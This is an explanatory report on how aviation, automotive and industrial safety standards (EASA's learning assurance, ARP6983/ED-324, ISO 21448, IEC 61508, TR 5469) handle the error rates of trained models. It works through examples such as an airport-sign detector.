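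Structural coverage depends on the assumption that untested behaviour leaves some code unexercised. The ground-spoiler program needed four tests for full MC/DC because its result depended on combinations of conditions. In a neural network, every image passes through all the units, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. A stricter measure could require testing each unit in both its active and inactive states. But a gap in that coverage still wouldn't reveal a missing requirement, since no requirement describes what a single unit is for.

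The last assumption is that correcting one error doesn't affect the rest of the program. This isn't always true of ordinary software, since a fix can introduce a new fault. But a programmer who edits one branch can use the trace data to check what else depends on it. Retraining can change any of the weights, and the result for every image depends on them. Suppose a detector misses 1,000 of 10,000 test images and a retrained version misses 900. The new version might have corrected 400 of the old mistakes and made 300 new ones. It would then miss fewer images overall, but it would also miss some signs that the old version always detected. If the developers used the missed images for retraining, they would also need new images for the next test.

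These problems don't apply to every mistake in a trained model. Workers may mislabel some training images, or a programmer may swap two colour channels when preparing the images. The model may also behave slightly differently on an aircraft's computer than on the machine used to train it. Engineers can find and correct such mistakes in the usual way, so rigorous development is still useful, though it can't guarantee that the finished model will make no mistakes.

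### An airport-sign detector

Pai shows how to turn a safety limit into a requirement for a model. His example, adapted from an earlier study, is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft is approaching a no-entry sign. A neural network reports whether each image from the aircraft's camera contains a sign. Because pilots are supposed to notice the signs themselves, a malfunction of the warning is only a minor failure condition, limited to 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai uses the detector's share of that limit and an average of two signs per flight to derive a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi, which means the detector may fail to confirm a sign on no more than one approach in 5,000.

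An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 46 metres during the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react, and needs another 20 metres to stop. If the detector can recognise a sign from 85 metres away, it has a little over a second to confirm it, and processes 12 images in that time. The software confirms a sign if it detects it in at least six of the 12 images, so it fails if it misses the sign in seven or more.

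Pai requires the model to miss a sign in at most 10% of images. If the 12 results are independent, the probability of at least seven misses is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images are misses. For exactly seven misses there are 792 ways, each with a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, and together they contribute 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the terms for eight or more misses brings the total to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. The failure probability reaches the limit when the miss rate is about 0.124, so Pai sets that as the highest tolerable generalisation error.

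The confirmation rule matters as much as the model. If five detections were enough to confirm a sign, the model could miss about 17% of images and stay within the limit. If seven were required, the model could miss only about 8%. But a looser rule is more likely to confirm a sign that isn't there. Pai hasn't yet included false detections and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

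To work out how many test images are enough, he uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured frequency is likely to be from the true one. With n independent images, the probability that the two differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). If testers will accept a probability δ of such a difference, they need

n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Pai sets δ to 0.001 and ε to 0.012, which is half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. These values require 26,393 images. If the model misses at most 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2%, leaving a margin below 12.4%. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for any distribution of the data. Pai suggests alternatives such as a normal approximation, which would need about 6,800 images for a miss rate near 10%.

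### Twelve images of the same sign

One camera takes the 12 images in little over a second, and they show the same sign in the same light. If mud covers half the sign in the first image, it still covers half in the last. In the extreme case, the detector finds the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. The failure probability then equals the miss rate for one image, 0.1, which is 500 times the limit.

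Much weaker dependence is enough to exceed the limit. If mud or low sun makes the detector miss every image on one approach in 1,000, the failure probability is at least 0.001, five times the limit, although the overall miss rate might still be 10%. Testers who measure only the miss rate per image couldn't tell this detector from one whose mistakes are independent.

Pai acknowledges that the images aren't independent, but says he uses the assumption to set requirements, not to verify them. Testers must check the system against all the requirements, including the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi, using realistic sequences of images. He also argues that random behaviour lies between a detector that is always right and one that is always wrong, so a detector that meets requirements derived from random behaviour will also meet the safety limit.

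This second argument works only if the requirements include the limit per taxi. A detector that misses all 12 images on one approach in ten meets the 10% per-image requirement but fails the safety limit by a wide margin. The 10% figure is therefore a reasonable training target, but meeting it isn't evidence that the system is safe.

Testers could check the per-taxi limit directly. By the rule for tests without failures, about 15,000 independent approaches with no missed sign would show at 95% confidence that the limit holds, provided the approaches had the same mix of airports, weather and light as real use. The test would be large but feasible, and it requires no assumption about how the images within an approach are related.

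### What if the limit were 10⁻⁹?

Suppose a missed sign could be catastrophic and the limit were 10⁻⁹ per approach, the strictest in civil aviation. With the same confirmation rule, Pai's formula would accept a model that misses 2% of images. If a single detection were enough to confirm a sign, a model that misses 17% of images would appear to meet the limit, because 0.17¹² is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Nearly all of that apparent safety comes from the independence assumption. If one approach in a million has a sign that the detector misses in every image, the system fails 1,000 times more often than the limit allows. To rule this out by testing whole approaches, engineers would need about three billion approaches without a miss, which is again the problem that Butler and Finelli described. Testing single images would still be practical, since Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.7 million images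 for a target miss rate of 1.6% and a margin scaled from Pai's. But that test would not measure how often misses occur together in the same approach.

### Harm without a fault

Carmakers have another way to classify such mistakes. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies", which can be gaps in the specification or limits on a component's performance. *Driving safety forward*, from the standards body BSI, describes the subject as "hazardous behavior in the absence of faults". A camera system that works as designed but can't recognise a pedestrian in fog has a performance insufficiency.

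A triggering condition is a specific condition in a driving scenario, such as fog, that sets off hazardous behaviour. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that is passing parked vehicles and can't correctly predict the behaviour of a pedestrian hidden from view. The triggering condition is the pedestrian in a hidden area, and the specification didn't mention that such areas could contain pedestrians. If trained models do the perception and decision-making, one remedy is to require training data with labelled hidden areas.

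This describes a trained model better than the term "fault" does. If engineers require a detector to miss at most 10% of images and it misses 8%, calling each miss a fault would be strange. The standard also directs attention to the conditions in which misses happen, which is the right place to look when mistakes cluster.

But an insufficiency is still a kind of systematic failure, because it recurs whenever the triggering condition recurs and replacing a part won't fix it. The MCAS failure on the 737 MAX would also count as an insufficiency, since the system did what its specification required. An insufficiency can also result from a mistake. If engineers forget to collect any images taken at night, the resulting misses come from an omission that a careful review could have found, and calling the problem an insufficiency shouldn't excuse them from correcting it.

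Werling and colleagues think that separate standards for faults and insufficiencies work well only when a driver can take over. In a lane-keeping system, engineers can develop a simple limiter under ISO 26262 to prevent violent steering. The driver can correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so the carmaker might need to show only that such drifts happen less than once in 1,000 hours, which road tests can confirm. Without an attentive driver, the same perception system has to meet strict demands for both faults and performance, and the two standards lead to overlapping work.

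BMW therefore combined the two approaches. Its engineers addressed software faults, which people could find and remove, with development rigour, as ISO 26262 asks. They expected some insufficiencies to remain, so they described these with random variables, such as the distance at which a sensor first locates an obstacle accurately. They then ran simulations using these variables and the frequency of each driving scenario to estimate the risk of injury.

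### Should model error be a probability?

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues against borrowing techniques from hardware safety. Software failures are systematic, so measuring them as if they were random is infeasible and doesn't help uncover the design problems behind them. The paper adds that machine-learning models are non-deterministic and too complex for such techniques.

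The claim that failure rates can't feasibly be measured is too strong for a detector that makes mistakes often, and Littlewood's argument about irregular inputs answers the objection about systematic causes. Non-determinism isn't a good reason to avoid probabilities either, because a fixed classifier is deterministic, and a probability would suit a model that chose its answers partly by chance even better. The objection about design problems is stronger. A miss rate of 10% doesn't show that the misses happen in low sun or that the training images came from only two airports, so engineers need to investigate individual mistakes as well as count them.

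A safety assessment that leaves out model error can miss a dangerous situation. The University of Hull's *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) compared versions of a vehicle safety model with and without a component that estimates whether the vehicle's speed-sign recognition can be trusted. When the recogniser had misread the limit and the car was going too fast, the version without the component still showed a fully safe state, while the version with it shifted towards its most cautious state. The version with the component also did so after a false alarm, which the paper treats as harmless. The test covered only a few scenarios, so it doesn't show how often the component would help.

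Werling and colleagues show how probabilities can help in designing a system. In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors, a camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distance with laser light), detect one. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. A standard Bayesian estimate gives them failure probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If their failures are independent, the system fails in about one encounter in 90,000. Confirming that figure by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as much data as the sensor estimates used.

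The saving depends on errors being independent, as it did for Pai's 12 images. Errors are more likely to be independent across sensors that work on different principles than across consecutive images from one camera, but Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background. In the example, if the second sensor's only miss happened on one of the two encounters that the third sensor missed, the whole system failed once in 1,000 encounters. Engineers who keep only the totals for each sensor would not notice this overlap. BMW's method therefore estimates performance separately for each scenario and models the causes of error that sensors share.

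### When conditions change

A model's failure probability depends on its conditions of use as well as on the model. Pai notes that his detector's miss rate is constant only while the distribution of its inputs is stable.

Suppose the detector misses 9.8% of images in most conditions and 30% in heavy rain, and that the 12 results are independent within each condition. If it rains heavily during one taxi in 100, the average miss rate is 10%, as Pai requires. But the failure probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit, because almost all the failures happen in heavy rain. At an airport where it rains heavily during one taxi in ten, the average miss rate is 11.8%, still below Pai's ceiling of 12.4%, but the failure probability is about 4 × 10⁻³, 20 times the limit.

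Engineers often treat each test of a model as a success or a failure and use Bayesian statistics to estimate a single failure probability for all conditions. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a separate probability for each operating situation, such as a type of weather or lighting, and weighting the results by how often each situation is likely to occur. This could reveal failures concentrated in particular situations. An operator at a rainy airport could change the weights without repeating the tests. The method can't estimate the failure probability for a situation that nobody listed.

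Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, used real recordings to test how changed conditions affect neural networks that detect cars in lidar data. They rejected detections whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold, which they chose from clear-weather recordings so that, on average, no more than 10% of the accepted detections in each frame would be wrong. In rain, with the same threshold, the average was about 17%. A common measure of how well uncertainty separates right detections from wrong ones barely changed, so it would not have revealed the increase in errors.

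Stricter thresholds caused a different problem by rejecting correct detections. When a threshold that Patel and Jung had chosen for a 1% limit still met that limit under new conditions, it rejected at least 71% of the correct detections. Each of those was a real car that would have been missing from the data sent to the route-planning software. One kind of mistake can therefore be rare while another is common, and Patel and Jung recommend a second limit for missed objects.

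Patel and Jung caution that frames from the same drive aren't independent, because they show much the same cars, road and weather. When they counted each recorded sequence as one unit, they had too little data to confirm that any threshold met the 1% limit or to show that changed conditions had broken a limit. The rain scenes also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the only reason for the increase. Under the rule for tests without failures, confirming a threshold at the 1% limit takes at least 368 independent sequences for each condition, in addition to at least 299 for choosing it. Their validation recordings came from two public datasets, with 150 sequences in one and 45 in the other, and only 24 of the 150 were daytime scenes in rain.

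## What do the new aviation rules for machine learning keep and change?

A trained model makes recurring mistakes that developers can count but cannot completely remove. Civil aviation grades software by development rigour and hardware by failure rate, so its regulators have had to decide which approach to use for such a model. EASA has given the fullest answer so far in its Concept Paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. EASA keeps development assurance levels but also asks for a failure probability wherever the safety assessment needs one. For now, it accepts no trained model at level A or B.

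The Concept Paper is early guidance on what EASA will expect from applicants, not a regulation. EASA is also using it as a basis for the rules it is now writing. An international committee is drafting an industry standard, and the FAA is working case by case.

### Learning assurance

EASA calls its method learning assurance. Like development assurance, it consists of planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors, but here the errors are in the learning process, such as mislabelled images or a bug in the code that prepares them. The finished model has to meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance", generalise well enough to new inputs and tolerate small disturbances.

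An airport-sign detector that stays within its permitted miss rate can therefore pass, although it still makes mistakes.

EASA also grades applications by how much authority the human keeps. At Level 1, the system informs or advises a person. At Level 2, it can decide and act, but the person can override it. At Level 3, the person has little or no chance to intervene. This grade and the assurance level together determine which objectives apply.

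### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. The left arm runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right arm runs back up through tests that check each step against the one opposite. Since nobody writes a trained model's behaviour line by line, EASA adds a second V for data and training, making a W. EASA worked out the scheme with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing flight-control software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes its stages.

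As in traditional development, engineers start by passing requirements down from the aircraft to the machine-learning constituent, which is one or more models together with their input and output processing. For the sign detector, these requirements would include the highest tolerable miss rate and the conditions in which it has to work. EASA adds requirements on the data, including their origin, the accuracy of the labels and how well the data represent real use.

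In data management, developers collect, label and clean the images and divide them into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare candidate models. They keep the test set aside until they have chosen a model.

The next step is learning process management. Before training, developers decide how they will measure performance, what kinds of network to try and how to choose between them. They then train and compare models and select one. In learning process verification, they run that model on the test set, study the images it gets wrong and estimate how well it will do on new images. They pass these results to the safety engineers.

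Models are normally trained on powerful computers. The aircraft's computer is much more limited, so developers may have to convert the model, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits. They have to document each conversion and show that it doesn't degrade the model's behaviour. They also measure the model's accuracy again on the aircraft's computer and check its running time and memory use there, as they would for any program.

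An independent check then confirms that the developers used the data correctly throughout and that the data still match the requirements. After that, engineers verify the whole system in the traditional way. DO-178C still applies to the code that runs the network.

Much of the new process would be familiar to an engineer who has worked under DO-178C. Developers still plan the work, control versions, and report derived requirements to the safety engineers. Traceability has changed most. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that reviewers can trace a version of the model back through its training runs to the raw data, instead of tracing a requirement to a line of code. If the detector does badly at night, that record can show that workers labelled the night images badly.

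### How much data is enough?

Developers can judge a data set only against a description of the conditions it should cover. EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system works and "operational design domain" for those in which the constituent works. The operational design domain is usually more detailed and might include the camera's contrast or the blur from vibration. It can also be narrower. If the warning system has to work in heavy rain but the detector doesn't, the system needs some other way to stay safe in those conditions.

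EASA suggests dividing the design domain into cells and counting the examples in each. If the sign detector's domain has five parameters, such as distance, sun angle and rainfall, and each has ten ranges, there are 100,000 cells. The 26,393 test images that Pai's calculation requires would leave at least 73,607 cells empty.

A data set should also be representative, which can conflict with filling every cell. A set with equal numbers of images in each cell contains far more heavy rain than most airports get, so its average miss rate isn't the rate in use. Developers can correct for this by weighting the cells if they know how often each condition occurs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes distributions as well as ranges in the design domain, because ranges alone would not distinguish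 a dry airport from a rainy one.

Werner and colleagues also note that EASA sets objectives without specifying how to meet them. EASA does not specify a method for completeness because, as its research project on machine-learning approval found, engineers have to assess it case by case, with several tools and usually a great deal of expert judgement. Any failure probability that developers measure on the data depends on that judgement.

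At higher assurance levels, EASA expects the test set to be strictly separate from the training and validation sets. At lower levels it may accept some overlap, which makes the measured performance look better than it is. Suppose a fifth of the test images were also in the training set, and the detector misses 2% of those and 12% of the new ones. The measured miss rate is 10%, but the rate on new images, which is what matters in service, is 12%.

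### Bounds on generalisation

A model usually does better on the images it learned from than on new ones, and the difference is called the generalisation gap. One of EASA's objectives is for developers to quantify a bound on this gap. They can then add the bound to the measured error as a margin. Pai, for example, allows for a true miss rate of 11.2% when the measured rate is 10%.

EASA accepts two ways to obtain the bound. The simpler one relies on images that played no part in training. For a single finished model, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent images needed. If developers compare several models on the same images and keep the best, the winner may partly have been lucky. To allow for M candidates, they can add up the chances of a misleading result, which gives

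n ≥ ln(2M/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

where ε is the margin and δ the accepted risk of being wrong. With Pai's values, 0.012 and 0.001, one model needs 26,393 images and 100 candidates need about 42,400. Cima and colleagues warn for this reason that developers must carefully control any evaluation of several models on the test set.

The other way uses the complexity of the model. Its crudest form counts every network that training could have produced. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible versions, and the formula then requires about 77 billion images. Researchers have more precise measures of complexity, but EASA expects that a bound may still require too large a margin. Developers would then have to constrain the training further or change the design of the system.

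Either kind of bound applies to the average over all inputs, so it wouldn't reveal failures that cluster in heavy rain. EASA acknowledges the averaging and suggests that developers look for regions of the design domain where errors cluster, then restrict the model's use or change the design around it.

### A level, a number or both?

EASA keeps the first step of the usual method for a trained model. Engineers use ARP4754B to assign an assurance level based on the severity of the failure condition, and they may not lower that level for items inside the constituent that contains the model.

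EASA also asks developers to list the ways the constituent can fail and choose performance measures that relate to them. If the safety assessment has to be quantitative, these measures should give "a conservative estimation of the probability of occurrence" of each kind of failure. Engineers then add the generalisation margin to the estimate and work out how later processing, such as a rule that confirms a sign only after several detections, changes the result.

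A trained model's errors can therefore count in the fault tree, unlike those of ordinary software. Suppose a trained model replaces the ordinary software in the imaginary airliner's monitor and misses one in 1,000 of the command unit's wrong commands, which occur at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The missed commands add 2 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour to the fault tree, 20 times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

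The hardware in that fault tree accounts for 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the permitted 10⁻⁹, so the model may miss at most three in every 100,000 wrong commands. About 100,000 representative tests without a failure would support that limit at 95% confidence, which is a lot of work but feasible. Since ARP4754B can allow a level C monitor beside a level A command unit, EASA's limit on trained models seems to leave room for such a design.

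Many models within the limit will need no probability calculation, because regulators mostly require one for hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions. A model that only gives advice, and whose worst effect is minor, would have an assurance level and performance requirements but would not appear in a fault tree.

EASA also divides uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as a lack of night images. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise. The learning-assurance objectives address epistemic uncertainty, while engineers assess aleatory uncertainty at system level and allow for it in any calculation. This resembles the older approach of using rigorous development to limit mistakes and probabilities to describe random failures, but the separation is less strict because the generalisation margin puts a number on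 part of the missing knowledge.

The Concept Paper says in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs more investigation. Partly for that reason, the safety work continues after approval. Developers have to record data in service and set thresholds in advance for checking their assumptions, and they can use the results to update the safety assessment.

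### The formal rules so far

EASA published its first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported a three-month consultation. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven systems. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), it also leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

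EASA's public summary of the proposal mentions neither assurance levels nor failure probabilities. It describes a general framework meant for all of aviation, including domains that have no DALs. The Concept Paper remains the clearest guide to how EASA would combine an assurance level with a failure probability.

A second proposal was due in 2026. EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that this proposal would link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. Aircraft manufacturers would learn from it what changes in practice. EASA (2026) didn't include the proposal when it listed its recent work for a conference of aviation authorities in September.

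In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers Level 3 systems, including operations with no human present.

### The joint draft standard

DO-178C became the common standard because an international committee wrote it and both the FAA and EASA accepted it. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE hope to repeat this with a standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their joint committee, which includes companies, regulators and universities, has been working on it since 2019.

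According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first issue of the standard covers only models that stay fixed in service and that developers trained by supervised learning, meaning from examples labelled with the right answer. Airborne models can have level C at most. The committee left human factors and information security for separate work.

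Like EASA, the committee uses a W-shaped process and treats the constituent as one unit for assurance. The new standard would sit between ARP4754B, which covers the system, and DO-178C, which covers the code, and would leave both largely unchanged. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that this middle layer is necessary because engineers have to put the software and hardware together before they can confirm that the installed model behaves like the trained one.

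The draft and EASA's Concept Paper differ on ground-based air traffic systems, which have their own assurance scales. The draft allows models up to assurance level 3 on one scale and software level 2 on another, but the Concept Paper excludes both levels. The first issue could therefore cover some ground systems that EASA isn't yet willing to approve.

Progress on the standard has been slow. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so early users may have to apply the standard without them.

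### Correct, or good enough?

Two statements in the committee's presentation are hard to reconcile. The first is that a deployed model is software, and is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". This treats the model like any other program, though a correct model may still have open problem reports (records of known defects). The second is that safety in machine learning is synonymous with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which means accepting that the model will make mistakes.

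On the most charitable reading, "correct" means the deployed model meets its requirements, including the thresholds. A sign detector allowed to miss up to 10% of images would then be correct if it missed 8% and incorrect if it missed 12%. The developers would also have to show that the installed version reproduces the trained one, which is a yes-or-no question.

Even so, whether a detector passes a threshold test depends partly on the sample. With 26,393 independent test images, a detector whose true miss rate is 10.1% has about a 30% chance of scoring 10% or less, and one whose true rate is 9.9% has about the same chance of scoring above 10%. Developers can allow for this by setting a margin, as EASA asks, but then they are reporting a level of confidence, which isn't clear from the word "correct".

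The safety assessment raises a more important problem. If engineers left the sign detector out of the fault tree because it was "correct and qualified", as they do with ordinary software, the calculation would omit the 8% of images the detector is known to miss. A model that has met a threshold has a known error rate, so any fault tree should include that threshold. The committee treats the hardware that runs the model as subject to random failure, but its presentation doesn't explain how the model's own accepted errors enter the calculation, whereas EASA's Concept Paper does.

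### What the FAA wants to measure

The FAA has taken a different route from EASA. It is gathering experience from individual projects before it writes general rules, and it starts with fixed models in low-risk functions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its concern about the joint draft is the emphasis on development processes instead of on evaluating the finished model. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and then support with evidence:

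| Characteristic | Meaning | For the sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data | The share of labelled images it gets right |
| Behaviour | The output inside the design domain, and the unintended output outside it | What it reports in daylight, and in a snowstorm it wasn't built for |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in prediction | The estimated miss rate on new images |
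| Level of confidence | A quantitative assessment of how good the output is | How sure developers are that the true miss rate is below 11.2% |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | Whether a little glare reverses the answer |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover the valid inputs | Images from all the expected kinds of airport, weather and light |

The National Research Council made a similar complaint about ordinary software when it asked certifiers to rely on direct evidence about the product. The complaint is stronger for trained models, because testers can measure the models' errors.

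But measurements of the finished model depend on how the test data were managed. An expected error of 10% is unreliable if a fifth of the test images were also in the training set, or if workers labelled the night images carelessly, and nobody can detect either problem from the weights. The disagreement also looks smaller than it first sounds, because EASA already expects measured performance, bounds and robustness for the model that runs on the aircraft.

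### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The avionics company Collins Aerospace took an early project through the FAA's process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to a pilot, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs far more computing. The function has level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company chose the function as a low-risk trial.

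Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its design domain, its training data and its training process, along with test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could show compliance with the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, the document it uses to settle new certification questions. The network had to meet the usual assurance requirements even though it was only a small part of a larger system.

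The case shows that a regulator can accept a neural network under existing rules, but it is about as easy as such cases get, because the worst effect is minor and the network imitates an existing algorithm. Developers could presumably run that algorithm on any combination of inputs to produce as many labelled examples as they wanted. A sign detector has no such reference, so people have to label its images.

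### Why nothing above level C?

EASA gives two reasons for its limit. It has little operational experience with its new guidance, and nobody has yet worked out an accepted way to meet several of the harder objectives at the highest levels. The committee describes the same limit as a guard against "novelty uncertainties". Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee's members, including regulators, haven't agreed on any guidance for levels A and B. These reasons suggest that the limit is temporary, and EASA promises to revisit it as experience grows.

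The arithmetic of testing gives a more durable reason. Suppose a trained model could cause a failure condition by itself, and its developers wanted to show with 95% confidence that it meets the whole limit:

| Level | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 copies running |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 125 days |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |
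| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

Testing stops being practical at roughly level C. Developers of ordinary software can then rely on the claim that they have removed the errors they found, but developers of a trained model expect errors to remain. Without either a measurement or such a claim, there is little to support the model at level A.

More service experience could help with level B. If 5,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year with an unchanged model running in the background and controlling nothing, they would accumulate 30 million hours in two years, though somebody would still have to recognise every failure in the recordings. Level A would take the same fleet 200 years, so the service experience that EASA is waiting for can't settle the question at that level.

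Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal analysis of neural networks among the methods that regulators are exploring. Engineers can prove that a network is correct only if they can define a correct answer, which is possible for some functions but not for recognizing a sign in a photograph. Werner and colleagues describe ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision using large tables of precalculated data. Neural networks can compress the tables to fit on certified hardware, but they lose some of the information. A hybrid design called Safety Net reduces the memory needed while keeping the data correct. Developers can find mistakes by comparing the compressed version with the original tables, so they can return to the traditional approach of finding and correcting errors.

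Designers can also pair a trained model with conventional software that limits the damage the model can do, so that the model needs only level C. This is probably the most realistic option for perception, but it works only if the conventional software can detect when the model is wrong.

None of the organisations has named a date for lifting the limit. The committee plans a second issue that will cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, but none of the further documents on EUROCAE's list has a title that refers to higher levels.

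EASA's interest in Level 3 will make the limit harder to keep. Mistakes by the cruise-level adviser or the sign detector matter little because pilots make the decisions and look out of the window. If nobody is on board or watching, the same mistakes can have much worse effects, and the functions would need level A or B. The limit in the previous Concept Paper would then exclude trained models from many of the operations that EASA explores in the new one.

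## What do industrial and automotive standards ask of machine learning?

Outside aviation, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still in force. Its software part has one entry on artificial intelligence, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", in the table of software architecture techniques. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, the table makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it as not recommended at every higher level.

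The entry's wording doesn't support a general ban on AI, although some engineers read it as one. Analog Devices takes it to cover any use of AI, and *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) describes AI as previously forbidden in an industry that works under IEC 61508. However, a developer may use a technique that is not recommended if they document the reason. The neighbouring entries are also ways for a running program to cope with a fault, such as retrying an operation, falling back to a reduced service or reconfiguring itself. A neural network that recognises people in camera images isn't correcting faults, so the entry doesn't settle whether such models are acceptable. The rest of the software part is a bigger obstacle, because most of its techniques depend on a written specification.

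The table in the railway software standard names artificial intelligence and machine learning directly, and gives no recommendation at its lowest grade. IEC is reviewing the entry. According to *Railway Applications*, the drafters plan an amendment with examples of uses outside safety-critical functions. Makers of factory machinery have had even less guidance. ISO's report on machine learning (2021) excludes safety systems that contain AI, such as safety-related sensors.

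### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO and IEC addressed the gap with a technical report, TR 5469, published in January 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024). A technical report gives guidance but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged as *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024).

The report has two scales. The usage level describes how much an AI element can affect safety:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
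|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A camera network that stops a robot |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no decisions | A model that looks for signs of a failing sensor |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that can make decisions | A tool that writes code for a trip |
| B2 | A development tool for a function that makes no decisions | A tool that writes code for a status display |
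| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model that controls a reactor's heating |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A sales forecast on a sealed-off computer |

The risk at Level C is easy to underestimate. The overpressure trip described earlier has a calculated failure probability of 0.0007, and the pressure runs away once in eight years. The vessel would therefore rupture about once in 11,400 years, within the operator's limit of once in 10,000. Suppose a trained model takes over the heating and causes a runaway every year. The trip would work as well as before, but the vessel would rupture about once in 1,400 years, seven times the operator's limit.

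The technology class describes how far existing standards can deal with the element:

| Class | Meaning | Usage levels A1 to C | Usage level D |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Developers can build and review it under existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |
| II | Existing standards cover only part of it, but developers can find further methods to achieve the properties that safety requires | Existing standards plus further requirements | Existing standards |
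| III | Existing standards don't cover it, and nobody knows further methods that would reduce the risk enough | No known route | Existing standards |

A model at levels A1 to C must finish learning before it goes into use, but a model at level D may keep learning because it can't affect the safety function.

The classes apply to elements, so one product can contain more than one class. The library that does a neural network's multiplications is ordinary software and belongs in class I, while the network itself is usually class II or III. A trained model can also be class I if it is simple enough for engineers to analyse and verify after training, as a linear formula with three coefficients might be.

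For class I elements, an annex of TR 5469 goes through the technique tables of IEC 61508 one by one. Coding rules fit the library but are very hard to apply to the network. The annex calls stateless design, in which a program keeps no memory between uses, inappropriate for AI elements. That looks wrong, or at least too broad, because a fixed detector that treats each image separately is stateless, and this makes its failure probability easier to establish, as Ladkin and Littlewood showed for ordinary software.

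### What class II involves

Most of the difficulty lies in Class II. Developers consider three stages: collecting the data, training the model, and producing outputs in use. For each stage, they list the properties the element needs, choose methods to achieve them, and set criteria for accepting the results. They then combine the results into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

TR 5469 gives the example of a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. Cameras feed a neural network, which estimates the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Conventional software turns these distances into a three-dimensional picture and stops the robot if something is too close. The network has usage level A1 because a wrong distance can prevent the stop, and the report puts it in class II.

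Distance estimation is much easier to specify than the airport-sign detector's task or the task of detecting every person, because a distance has a correct value that testers can measure. Developers can therefore require a certain number of pixels to be within a stated tolerance, whatever technology produces them.

In the report's example, developers assess this network on pixels, images, sequences and whole data sets. Sequences matter most because mistakes can cluster, as they could in Pai's airport-sign detector. A network might get 99% of pixels right and still miss a black trolley for three seconds. However, the example includes no thresholds for these measures and doesn't link them to a SIL.

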